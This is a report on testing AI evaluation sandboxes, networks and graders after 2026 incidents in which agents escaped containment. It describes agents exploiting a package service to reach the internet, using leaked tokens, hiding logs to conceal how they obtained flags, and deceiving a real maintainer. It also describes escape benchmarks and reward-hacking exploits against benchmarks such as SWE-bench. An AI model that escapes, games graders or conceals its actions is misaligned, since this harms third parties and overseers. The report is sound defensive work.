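AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, the simulated networks where it tests models' hacking skills. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests most likely to involve an attack had the loosest network rules. Staff must now justify internet access each time, whereas it used to be the default. AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. In July, general security monitoring detected the agents' actions only afterwards. AISI is redesigning its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

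AISI is also auditing its past evaluations and intends to have METR conduct an independent review. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remains.

These are sensible responses to an incident in which no barrier failed. The solvability checks test the setup, but they are not adversarial, and AISI's August list of lessons includes no exercise in which someone attacks the new controls. That omission is notable because AISI had already used an agent as the adversary in its earlier OpenClaw experiment. The new network controls would be an obvious target for the same method.

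### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

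Anthropic also reviewed transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found no cases of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to outside systems being compromised, but setup red teaming should find such faults before models do.

Anthropic's measures include two adversarial tests. In one, it gives unreleased models the task of escaping its virtualisation stack, the software that separates sandboxes from the machines they run on, and it then repairs the weaknesses they find. The other is a practice that Anthropic has asked every outside organisation to adopt if it tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before the evaluation, the model that is about to be tested attacks the sandbox:

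1. The model studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses.
2. It then tries to escape, under instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access during the test. Ideally, it sits inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends red teaming the evaluation setup at length, because the evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and each run gives the model another chance to find a weakness.

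Partners should also verify the network configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable in principle, and state what is in scope. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. In the Irregular incidents, Anthropic's models were wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

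Anthropic has tested sandboxes this way since it developed Mythos Preview, using its models to probe the ones that run its own training and evaluation workloads. This testing had been under way for months before the incidents, but nobody had applied it to the environments where the connection was open. Anthropic says its containment and monitoring work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

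Someone also has to act on the findings. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities for reward hacking. It reinstated those environments only after fixing them. But it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

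Anthropic has separately added to its pre-release tests a cyber task that has no permitted solution. The task tests whether the model will break the rules when it cannot succeed within them. Anthropic added it after finding misalignment more severe than its earlier pre-release audits had indicated.

### What OpenAI changed

After the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and red team its research environments but did not say what the red team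 found.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which separate the code from the host more strongly than containers do. Independent controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster restrict network access. OpenAI also prohibits direct and indirect internet access for this work, except through a cached service for specific purposes. These measures are meant to prevent a single compromised service from opening a way out, as Artifactory did. The strictest rules apply to cyber work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities. Many of these workloads were still paused in August.

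These requirements apply to training as well as testing, which matters because agents first learned to misuse Artifactory in training runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring the models' reasoning and actions takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

The adversarial part of the programme is less complete than the controls. Besides the planned red-team agents, OpenAI is adding automated probers, which regularly test whether controls work as intended, and tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. A prober that repeated the agents' requests after the rebuild could have detected that Artifactory regained internet access on 8 July.

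On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced only a review of its approach to tests run by outside partners. The review covers scope, internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. Irregular is writing a white paper on containment, and OpenAI plans to contribute. Neither announcement mentions testing a partner's setup by attacking it.

| Organisation | Attacks on the setup | Other checks | Main new controls |
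|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None in its August list of lessons | Solvability checks, an audit of past evaluations and a planned METR review | Justified internet access, finer network rules and live monitoring |
| Anthropic | Models try to escape its virtualisation stack; partners have the tested model attack the sandbox before runs | Configuration and solvability checks, and transcript review | No internet by default, stronger isolation and a classifier that blocks escape attempts |
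| OpenAI | Red teaming during the August pause, with continuous attacks by agents in development | Automated probers | Virtual-machine sandboxes, two layers of network isolation, live monitoring and faster shutdown |

### Official requirements

All three organisations present these changes as responses to the incidents, not as compliance with a rule. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published on 28 August, the advisory firm's experts still saw open questions about which standards, controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

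The relevant European guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI companies and refers to both the code and California's Senate Bill 53. The policies commit developers to evaluate whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of capability, but a developer could do this without red teaming the environment in which it runs the evaluations.

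OpenAI's governance framework sets out how the company meets the European and Californian laws. Its processes cover models deployed externally and, in some cases, the risk that internal models circumvent oversight. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so the framework would cover a similar test only under its provision for internal use. This does not settle whether the Code itself requires evaluators to attack their environments repeatedly, so it would be premature to call such testing a legal duty.

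US arrangements are looser. Cybersecurity Dive describes CAISI's new evaluations of AI models as voluntary and reports that it was unclear which testing standards the centre would use. In Congress, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. They would also have to report a short list of severe events, but only when these happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a structured test, so a similar event might not have to be reported even if it were severe enough.

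Anthropic's conditions for its testing partners are more specific than any of these official measures, because Anthropic asks for an attack on the sandbox before the evaluation. But these are a private company's terms, and they apply only to organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

### Who should carry out the tests

Forrester asks for independent containment tests but does not say who should be independent of whom. The team that built a setup knows it best and can repair it quickly. But the team may still hold the assumptions that caused a fault, and it may be under pressure to let an evaluation finish before a model's release.

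Anthropic's case shows the weakness of relying on an organisation to discover its own incidents. A letter to the company, published by the office of US Representative Casar, notes that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's reading, but Anthropic's account that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review supports it.

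Anthropic now recommends using the tested model as the attacker. A sandbox that resists a human team or a weaker model may still fail in the real run, because a new frontier model might find a zero-day that they never would. But the evaluator can't rely on the model's own report of the result. OpenAI found that agents in its incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide how they had obtained a flag. A model might likewise find a way out and not report it, so the people supervising need evidence from outside the sandbox. They should also wipe the environment afterwards, because OpenAI's agents made good use of notes left by earlier agents.

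Anthropic and AISI have both chosen METR as their outside reviewer. An outsider has less reason to play down a fault, but the organisation under review may still control what the reviewer sees, as OpenAI did when it set the dates for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Both planned reviews examine past incidents. They could explain why a setup failed, but an evaluator would have to commission a separate attack test to find out whether the repaired setup works.

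When a partner runs the evaluation, the developer has its own reason to test the setup. Under Anthropic's practices, the partner attacks its own sandbox and checks its own configuration, and Anthropic does not describe repeating those checks. The partner's staff could run the long escape test, since knowing the setup helps. The developer could then try to reach an outside address from inside the partner's sandbox before it supplies a model with reduced safeguards, which takes minutes and requires no special skill.

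## Testing the sandbox, the network and the credentials

A containment test compares what an agent can reach from its sandbox with what the evaluator meant it to reach. Checking the sandbox's own settings is not enough, because every service the agent may contact has connections of its own. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) applies this to the allowlist, the list of destinations a sandbox may contact. An agent that takes over a service on the list can reach anything that service can reach. GitLab therefore advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it faced the public internet.

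### The order of the test

A tester can work through the setup in six steps:

1. List every system the agent should be able to contact, what it may do there, and which credentials it holds.
2. From inside the sandbox, measure what the agent can actually contact and what its credentials open.
3. Assume that the agent has taken over each permitted service in turn.
4. Trace where each takeover leads, through further services if necessary.
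5. Remove or narrow the connections that lead outside the authorised systems.
6. Measure everything again.

Without a list of intended connections, the tester cannot tell which connections are faults. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* describes a sandbox as an enforceable contract about what the code inside may observe, consume and affect, and it advises readers to test a rule instead of checking that it exists. A firewall setting shows only what somebody intended, so the tester has to send a request that the firewall should block to find out whether it works.

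The list should also separate read access from write access. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, agents with access to its web cache used it to write as well as read. Using access tokens that other people had exposed, they created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay there to forward their requests. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July break-in. A tester could have found the fault earlier by trying to send harmless data through the cache to a server OpenAI owned.

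Step 3 means the tester doesn't need rare skills. An expert might need weeks to find an unknown flaw in a package service, or might never find it. But anyone with the administrator's password can log in to the service and see what it can contact. If taking over the service would give an attacker no further access, an undiscovered flaw in it matters much less.

Drawing the setup as a graph helps. Each system is a point, and an arrow from one system to another means that the first may open a connection to the second. The agent's direct reach is every point one arrow away from the sandbox. Its full reach is every point it could get to by following arrows and taking over each system along the way. For each place that the agent must not reach, the tester counts the minimum number of systems it would have to take over to get there. Zero means that the agent can go there now, and one means that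 a single flaw is enough.

Some routes do not appear in the firewall's settings. An agent with a key to a cloud account can reach that account from anywhere it can use the key. A service that stores one run's files and shows them to another connects the two runs. OpenAI calls indirect routes "transitive paths", and its examples include shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. An agent that controls a firewall can also open new routes for itself, which is why OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

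### A sandbox that may contact only a package service

Suppose an evaluator runs the Python bug-fixing test in a sandbox that is allowed to contact only a package service. The package service is allowed to contact the whole internet to download packages. Other sandboxes use the same service.

The tester tries to contact an outside address from the sandbox, and the network blocks the request. From this test alone, she would report that the sandbox had no internet access. She then logs in to the package service as its administrator and tries the same address. This time the request succeeds, so an agent that took over the package service could reach the internet. The evaluator then makes a series of repairs, and the tester repeats both tests after each one.

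| State of the setup | What the sandbox can contact directly | What a takeover of the package service adds | Takeovers needed to reach the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | The package service | The whole internet and the other sandboxes' packages | 1 |
| A separate firewall limits the service to two public package registries | The package service | The two registries and the other sandboxes' packages | 2 |
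| The evaluator copies the packages in beforehand and cuts the service's outside connection | The package service | The other sandboxes' packages | No known route |
| Each run also gets its own copy of the service | The package service | Nothing outside the run | No known route |

The direct measurement gives the same result in every row, although the risk differs greatly between them. The last column is less certain than it looks, because the count assumes that each takeover needs a separate flaw. If one administrator password opens both the package service and the firewall, an attacker needs only one takeover instead of two. The graph also contains only the connections the tester knows about.

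If the evaluator copies the packages in beforehand but forgets one, the agent may fail a task that it could have solved, or may look for another way to get the package. The evaluator therefore has to check that every task still has a solution. After the break-in, OpenAI went further and removed Artifactory from the affected research environment.

GitLab suggests some easier changes. A sandbox that only downloads packages doesn't need the service's administrative functions or the ability to renew access tokens, so the evaluator can block both. The evaluator can also limit the service's outgoing connections to the registries it needs, and watch for connections that stay open or a run of requests for packages that don't exist. GitLab, writing before OpenAI published its full timeline, presents the token flaw and the flaw that gave internet access as parts of one escape. In OpenAI's timeline,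 agents used the token flaw in June and escaped in July through a different one. Blocking token renewal would therefore not have prevented the July escape, but limiting outgoing connections probably would have.

The graph should include the grader too. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents configure the environments in which software runs, sends the agents' traffic through a logged proxy that allows only package and image registries, and it checks the isolation with live probes. But the builds on the grader's side had unrestricted internet access. If such a build runs instructions that the agent wrote, those instructions have more network access than the agent had while it was working. *FDE-Bench* aims to prevent accidental and opportunistic access, which is reasonable for configuration tasks but would be too weak for a test of hacking skills.

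### Cheap checks, and what they miss

Four checks take minutes each, require little expertise and can run automatically before every evaluation.

| Check | What the tester does | Why a failure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Tries to contact a server that the evaluator owns, from inside the sandbox | The agent could act on real systems |
| Name resolution | Looks up the address of an outside website from inside the sandbox | The lookup itself can carry data out, even if the network blocks ordinary connections |
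| Fictional targets | Searches the public internet for every company, website and machine named in the task | The agent could attack the real owner of the name |
| Live credentials | Searches files, settings and shared storage for keys, and checks whether each one still works | The agent could use somebody else's access |

A domain name that matches a real website is harmless if the sandbox is closed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, such a name became dangerous because the connection was also open. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. An agent may recognise these endings as artificial, so an evaluator who wants a more realistic name can register a domain for the test.

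The credential check should find out who else uses each key. The agents at OpenAI built their first message board with their shared Artifactory credentials, without exploiting any flaw. Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the model's API keys outside the environment so that an agent cannot find them. But a search of the sandbox cannot find keys that strangers have leaked elsewhere. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face users' tokens on the public web, and only the network boundary could have kept the agents from reaching them.

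A skilled attacker finds flaws that aren't on any checklist. Artifactory is closed-source, and GitLab points out that the agents had no public advisory to consult, so they had to find its flaws by probing. They also used ordinary features in ways nobody had foreseen. After OpenAI restricted the requests that agents could make to Artifactory, the agents left messages in folder names instead of files. A tester who had checked only whether agents could still exchange files might have concluded that they could no longer communicate through Artifactory. Later, agents moved data by combining public web services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages.

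Checks that take little effort should still come first. A skilled attacker's time is expensive, and it makes little sense to spend it finding out that someone left the sandbox connected to the internet.

### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

The best public evidence on how well models break out of sandboxes comes from a benchmark by researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put each agent in a container with a planted weakness and told it to escape the container, without telling it what the weakness was. To succeed, the agent had to retrieve a flag from the host machine.

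That host was itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped from the container was still inside a second barrier. The harness ran outside both barriers and sent the agent's commands in. The 18 scenarios cover three layers:

- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. In one of them, an account has broader permissions than it needs.
- Eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and sets their privileges. They include containers with too much access to the host and outdated runtime software.
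- Six concern the kernel, the shared core of the operating system. Most of them use old kernel flaws that vendors have since fixed.

Every planted weakness belongs to a documented class and has a known solution, which the researchers used to confirm that each scenario was solvable. One expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated the scenarios independently. No two experts differed by more than two points on any scenario.

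Each model made five attempts per scenario, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The strongest models usually solved the scenarios at levels 1 and 2, which are mostly misconfigurations that a specialist could exploit in under half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any scenario at levels 4 or 5. Overall, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts, Opus 4.5 in 49% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%.

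Averaged over many scenarios, the success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. Many attempts cost around a dollar. Marchand and colleagues warn that the absence of successes at a small budget does not rule out a vulnerability. For containment tests, this means that a rehearsal with a small budget is weak evidence about an evaluation that gives the agent a hundred times as much.

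The researchers soon updated their results by testing newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had damaged it with its own exploit. According to the paper, this came about four and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. Some of the improvement may come from the token budget, which was 40 times larger, but an evaluator who relied on the original results would have badly underestimated what a model could do by April.

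These results show that a common misconfiguration is enough to let a capable agent out of a container. They do not measure how likely a real sandbox is to fail, because the researchers planted a weakness in every scenario, told the agents to escape and had no defenders watching. Misconfiguration was already a practical problem in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 found a misconfigured control interface on the machine hosting its evaluation and used it to read protected files. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation, which relies on containers, as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with further restrictions on the container inside it.

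AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the original results from March, reports that every successful breakout used a previously disclosed vulnerability. Four months later, OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw nobody had known about. AISI's finding was accurate, but it reflected the benchmark's design more than the models' limits. The researchers had deliberately left out unknown flaws so that they could compare models on a fixed set of weaknesses. An agent with an easier, known way out also has little reason to look for a new one.

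The benchmark would not have covered the July route in any case. OpenAI's agents escaped through an application, the package service, and the benchmark leaves out flaws in applications because these depend on which software an evaluator installs. It also leaves out escapes from the virtual machine to the physical host, so its results don't show how well the outer barrier holds.

### Using the strongest model to attack the sandbox

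The benchmark results support Anthropic's advice to let the tested model attack the sandbox if that model is strong, since Haiku 4.5 would have missed many weaknesses that Opus 4.5 found. A newer model is not always a better attacker, as GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for GPT-5. If a stronger model than the tested one is available, it makes sense to have it attack the sandbox too.

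The first stage of Anthropic's procedure, studying the configuration, resembles an experiment by Marchand and colleagues, who told two models which weakness was present. With small budgets, this hint helped both models a lot. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. An evaluator already has the configuration, so sharing it takes almost no effort. But sharing it could narrow the model's search, so some attempts should start without it.

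A failed attack is difficult to interpret because the model may have refused or given up, rather than been stopped by the sandbox. GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of all its attempts contained language that resembled a refusal. Models also claim successes that never happened, as DeepSeek-R1 did in 87% of its failed attempts, so the evaluator should judge the result by whether the model retrieved a flag from outside the sandbox. Planting a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox also helps, because a model that misses it probably wasn't trying hard enough or wasn't able to find much.

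The rehearsal should give the model at least as large a budget as the evaluation will. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Even a long rehearsal with one agent would not reproduce hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries. An evaluator who plans many simultaneous runs should therefore rehearse with several agents at once and tell them to look for ways to communicate.

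The rehearsal is itself dangerous because the evaluator tells a model with reduced safeguards to break out of the sandbox. If the sandbox has a serious flaw, the model may be the first to exploit it. Anthropic therefore forbids internet access during this test and prefers to put the sandbox inside a second one.

The second sandbox can be faulty too. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two of them used default login details that the researchers, though they were building a sandbox for escape tests, had left on the virtual machine that served as the outer layer. The researchers fixed these faults, and the agents had not escaped from the virtual machine. But the agents also had a connection to the public internet, so the outer layer protected the researchers' machines better than it protected anyone else's. Anthropic's ban on internet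 access would have removed this weakness.

Adding a third sandbox would raise the same question again, because no number of layers can prove that the outermost one has no flaws. But the evaluator can check that layer separately and limit the damage if it fails. The simplest way to check it is for a tester to log in to the outer layer, as if the inner sandbox had already failed, and run the four easy checks from there. This requires no exploit and shows what an escaped agent could do next.

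To limit the damage from a failure, the evaluator can run the rehearsal on a machine with no valuable data or live credentials. The harness can run outside the agent's environment, as it does in SandboxEscapeBench, so that the environment needs no network connection to the model. The machine should not host other evaluations, since some exploits in the benchmark's longer runs crashed the whole virtual machine.

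With these precautions, the rehearsal is probably worth the risk before a cyber evaluation, where the same model would otherwise run in the same sandbox thousands of times with less supervision. The rehearsal is harder to justify for a model that answers written questions and has no tools.

### Attempts to score sandboxes

Because two sandboxes can differ so much, evaluators and customers would like a way to compare them. The developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and records. The taxonomy appeared in March 2026 and is still open to community review. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

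- 0 means no protection.
- 1 means a rule that the agent can ignore.
- 2 means a rule that software enforces.
- 3 means a rule that the operating system's kernel enforces and nobody can undo once it applies.
- 4 means that there is nothing to attack, for example because the sandbox has no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely an operator can adjust the control.

Scoring a sandbox's protections separately reveals weaknesses that a single label would hide. E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 4 for isolation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because agents can read the secrets in its settings. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security.

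The chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, tried to score OpenAI's evaluation sandbox from public statements. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, he gave its network a 2 and its credentials a 0 or 1, but he found no information about files or resource limits. He also noted that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency stop, and that its score for records doesn't reflect how quickly a warning reaches a person.

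A more basic problem is that the scores rate barriers without identifying the routes through them. Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. By the Coder executive's estimate, OpenAI's network met that threshold, but agents still got out. A higher score might not have helped. The article argues that a boundary enforced below the level of applications gives a stronger guarantee, but OpenAI's outbound controls did block the agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The same allowlist enforced by the kernel would still have included the package service.

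The rule for combining products has a similar weakness. When two products run together, georgebuilds takes the higher score at each layer, which is right only if the stronger product controls every route. If one product filters web traffic but a helper program can bypass it, the agent will use the helper program, so the lower score applies.

Most of the published scores also come from product documentation. The taxonomy includes a probe that can test a real sandbox, and its results would be more useful than a manufacturer's description. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) instead uses measurements to compare sandbox software by how much of the host it exposes, what information it leaks, its history of vulnerabilities and how fast its makers fix them. The study takes its threat model from AISI's guidance and assumes a hostile agent with no outgoing network connection. Its results can help an evaluator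 choose sandbox software but do not apply to routes through a permitted service.

Companies also use SandboxEscapeBench to support claims about their products. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that none of the scenarios led to an escape from the company's isolation product when it was properly configured. Edera ran this test itself. The result suggests that the product is not vulnerable to the weaknesses in those scenarios, but the benchmark contains no attacks designed for Edera's product.

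A score can show an evaluator which layer has no protection, and customers can use it to ask specific questions. *AI Sandboxes* stresses that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but that other claims about a sandbox need their own evidence. Even the isolation claim depends on which services the sandbox is allowed to contact in a particular evaluation, so the evaluator still has to trace the connections.

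### Realistic tests in a closed environment

Strict isolation can make a test less accurate. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, argues that if evaluators block every difficult route in advance, the result may understate what a model could do for an attacker. A real attacker can search the web, download tools and deceive people. Marchand and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might have done better with web search or more developed tools. A developer that underestimates a model for this reason may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

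A closed environment can also look like a test. Reserved domain names and empty mailboxes are obvious clues, and AISI's OpenClaw agent found the institute's name in its network settings. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluator learns less about how it will behave in use. If it holds back, its capability score will understate what it can do.

The Irregular incidents show the opposite danger, that an agent may mistake a real environment for a test. The Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic as writing that Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing its package would be an attack if the environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Evaluators should therefore not rely on an agent to notice when it has left the test, whether or not the environment looks convincing.

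These objections show that evaluations need realistic surroundings, but most of those surroundings can be inside the closed environment. Diario TI proposes raising the realism in stages:

1. The agent works in a simulated network with copies of real services and invented targets.
2. It then works in a monitored environment with real destinations whose owners have agreed to take part, and with decoy data.
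3. It gets access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for any action that would change something.

In the first stage, an evaluator can give the agent a search engine over saved web pages, a package service with its contents already loaded, and a company whose employees are played by language models. In the most serious sequence of actions in AISI's July tests, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A simulated project with a simulated maintainer could have revealed the same willingness to deceive without involving a real person.

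Every simulated service adds software that the agent might take over, so the tester has to include it in the graph. But if the new services have no connection to the outside, taking one over gives the agent access only to other parts of the simulation. An evaluator can therefore make the environment much more detailed without bringing the agent closer to the internet.

Evaluators can also measure how realistic the environment is. For its automated audits of coding models, Anthropic developed a "realism win rate", which measures how easily the transcripts can be told apart from real use. It has also studied whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments makes the audits more realistic. A similar measure could show which details of a simulated network reveal that it is a test, and the evaluator could fix those before considering a real connection.

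Comparing scores between stages would help answer the capability objection. If agents do no better with authorised real targets than with simulated ones, the evaluator has little reason to open the network further. If they do much better, the evaluator can look for what the simulation lacked and add it. The comparison cannot settle every case, because some behaviour may appear only on the live internet, where people and systems are unpredictable.

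For those cases, AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. Diario TI also proposes separating the authority to design a test from the authority to stop it, so that the team trying to measure a model's maximum capability does not decide alone whether a connection stays open.

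## Testing the tasks and the grader

Even if the sandbox contains an agent completely, the grader may pass work that doesn't solve the task, or fail work that does. Attacking the grader mostly reveals false passes, because the attacker is trying to pass without solving the task. To find correct work that the grader rejects, somebody has to solve the task properly and check the score.

### How an agent can fool a grader

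Wang and colleagues studied known cases of reward hacking before they built BenchJack, the tool they used to audit ten benchmarks. In one case, the developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the real fixes in the repositories' histories.

SWE-bench also has a flaw that lets an agent pass without fixing anything. The harness applies the agent's changes to the code and runs the tests in the same container. It first restores the known test files, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting them. But it leaves new files in place, and the testing program automatically loads a certain kind of settings file, which can contain code. A nine-line file can change every reported result to a pass, and the harness then counts the task as solved. With this method, BenchJack passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench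 Verified.

Wang and colleagues sort such flaws into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | Cause | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SkillsBench runs both in one container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench did this with the agent's final answer to database tasks |
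| Prompt injection | A model judge may take the agent's text for instructions | WebArena put the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts the right words anywhere in an answer | On some WebArena tasks, a long list of possible answers passed |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some route through the grader skips the check | MLE-bench did not count a crash of the scoring program as a failure |
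| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes a result the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench gave one of its components control over the host's containers |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues list the SWE-bench flaw under isolation failure in one place and under trust in untrusted output in another. Some flaws do little harm alone. Internet access helps an agent to cheat only if there is something useful online, as there was for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Its visible and hidden parts were made by splitting public data with a fixed procedure, so an agent with internet access could download the original data and work out the hidden labels.

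Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist for benchmark authors. The Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no items in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, input handling, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh calls for an attack on the whole pipeline and a code review. For each input the scorer reads, the reviewer considers what would happen if the agent controlled it.

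### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

A person can work through the checklist by hand, but every new benchmark and every revision needs another pass. BenchJack automates the work by guiding a coding agent, Claude Code in the published audit, through a fixed sequence:

1. Map the setup. The agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions and the stored answers, and marks each place where data from the agent under test reaches the grader.
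2. Scan for flaws. The agent goes through the eight classes and records each flaw with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects. Ordinary code scanners help with obvious patterns, but they miss most errors of logic.
3. Build an exploit. The agent writes a program that aims for the highest possible score without solving anything, then runs it and improves it.
4. Check the exploit. The agent rereads the program, corrects any breach of the rules and lists only the tasks that the exploit passed.
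5. Patch the benchmark. A second coding agent studies the exploit and repairs the flaws.
6. Attack again. BenchJack audits the patched version from the beginning.

The rules in step 4 are meant to limit the exploit to what a model could do in a legitimate run. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and run it with its normal agent harness, with a simple program supplying the replies a model would give. It may not change the benchmark beforehand, and it may rely only on information a model could see and actions it could take during the run. Without these rules the result would mean little, because anyone who controls the harness can award any score.

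The ten benchmarks cover software engineering, machine learning, web browsing, desktop use, network management and command-line work. BenchJack found 219 flaws in them and built a working exploit for each benchmark. Most flaws affected either one task or every task. The number of flaws in a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how easy it is to cheat, because one flaw in the shared scoring code can be worse than dozens that each affect a single task.

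The detailed results largely support the near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks. The lowest of these scores was on SkillsBench, where the exploit passed 79 of 88 tasks. The other nine tasks failed because of technical problems with their containers, not because the grader blocked the exploit. The exploit did much worse on AgentBench, which is not one of the nine benchmarks, passing 300 of 903 tasks.

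The WebArena result is less convincing. WebArena uses a model to judge some answers, and the program that replaced the agent's model also answered calls meant for the judge model, so it approved its own work. A model under test can't normally do that. BenchJack had other ways to pass many WebArena tasks, but the reported 100% probably overstates what an agent could achieve.

### When a patch holds and when the design has to change

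After one round of patches, almost all of the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then looked for new ones:

| Benchmark | Hack rate before | Hack rate after one patch | Why the new attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Credit for declaring a task impossible without giving a reason |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks still ran in the agent's environment |
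| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | The grader still trusted the test log |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | The agent's code still ran inside the grader |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | The grader still trusted the test log |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Shared container, with administrator rights for the agent |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Shared container, with administrator rights for the agent |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Hidden labels still recoverable from public data |
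| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Shared sandbox, where the agent could write the score file |

Only the patches for the first four benchmarks cut the hack rate by more than half. Wang and colleagues continued with those four, and after three rounds of patching the hack rate was under 10% on each and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. In their abstract, they describe this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of all but AgentBench, where the rate started at a third.

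Terminal-Bench shows why many of the other patches failed. Its harness used to read the test results from a terminal whose contents the agent could control. The patch made the harness run the tests outside that terminal and put a secret random marker before and after their output, so that it could ignore any other text. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the program that ran them with one that printed a false result. That result then appeared between the markers, which couldn't show whether real tests had produced it.

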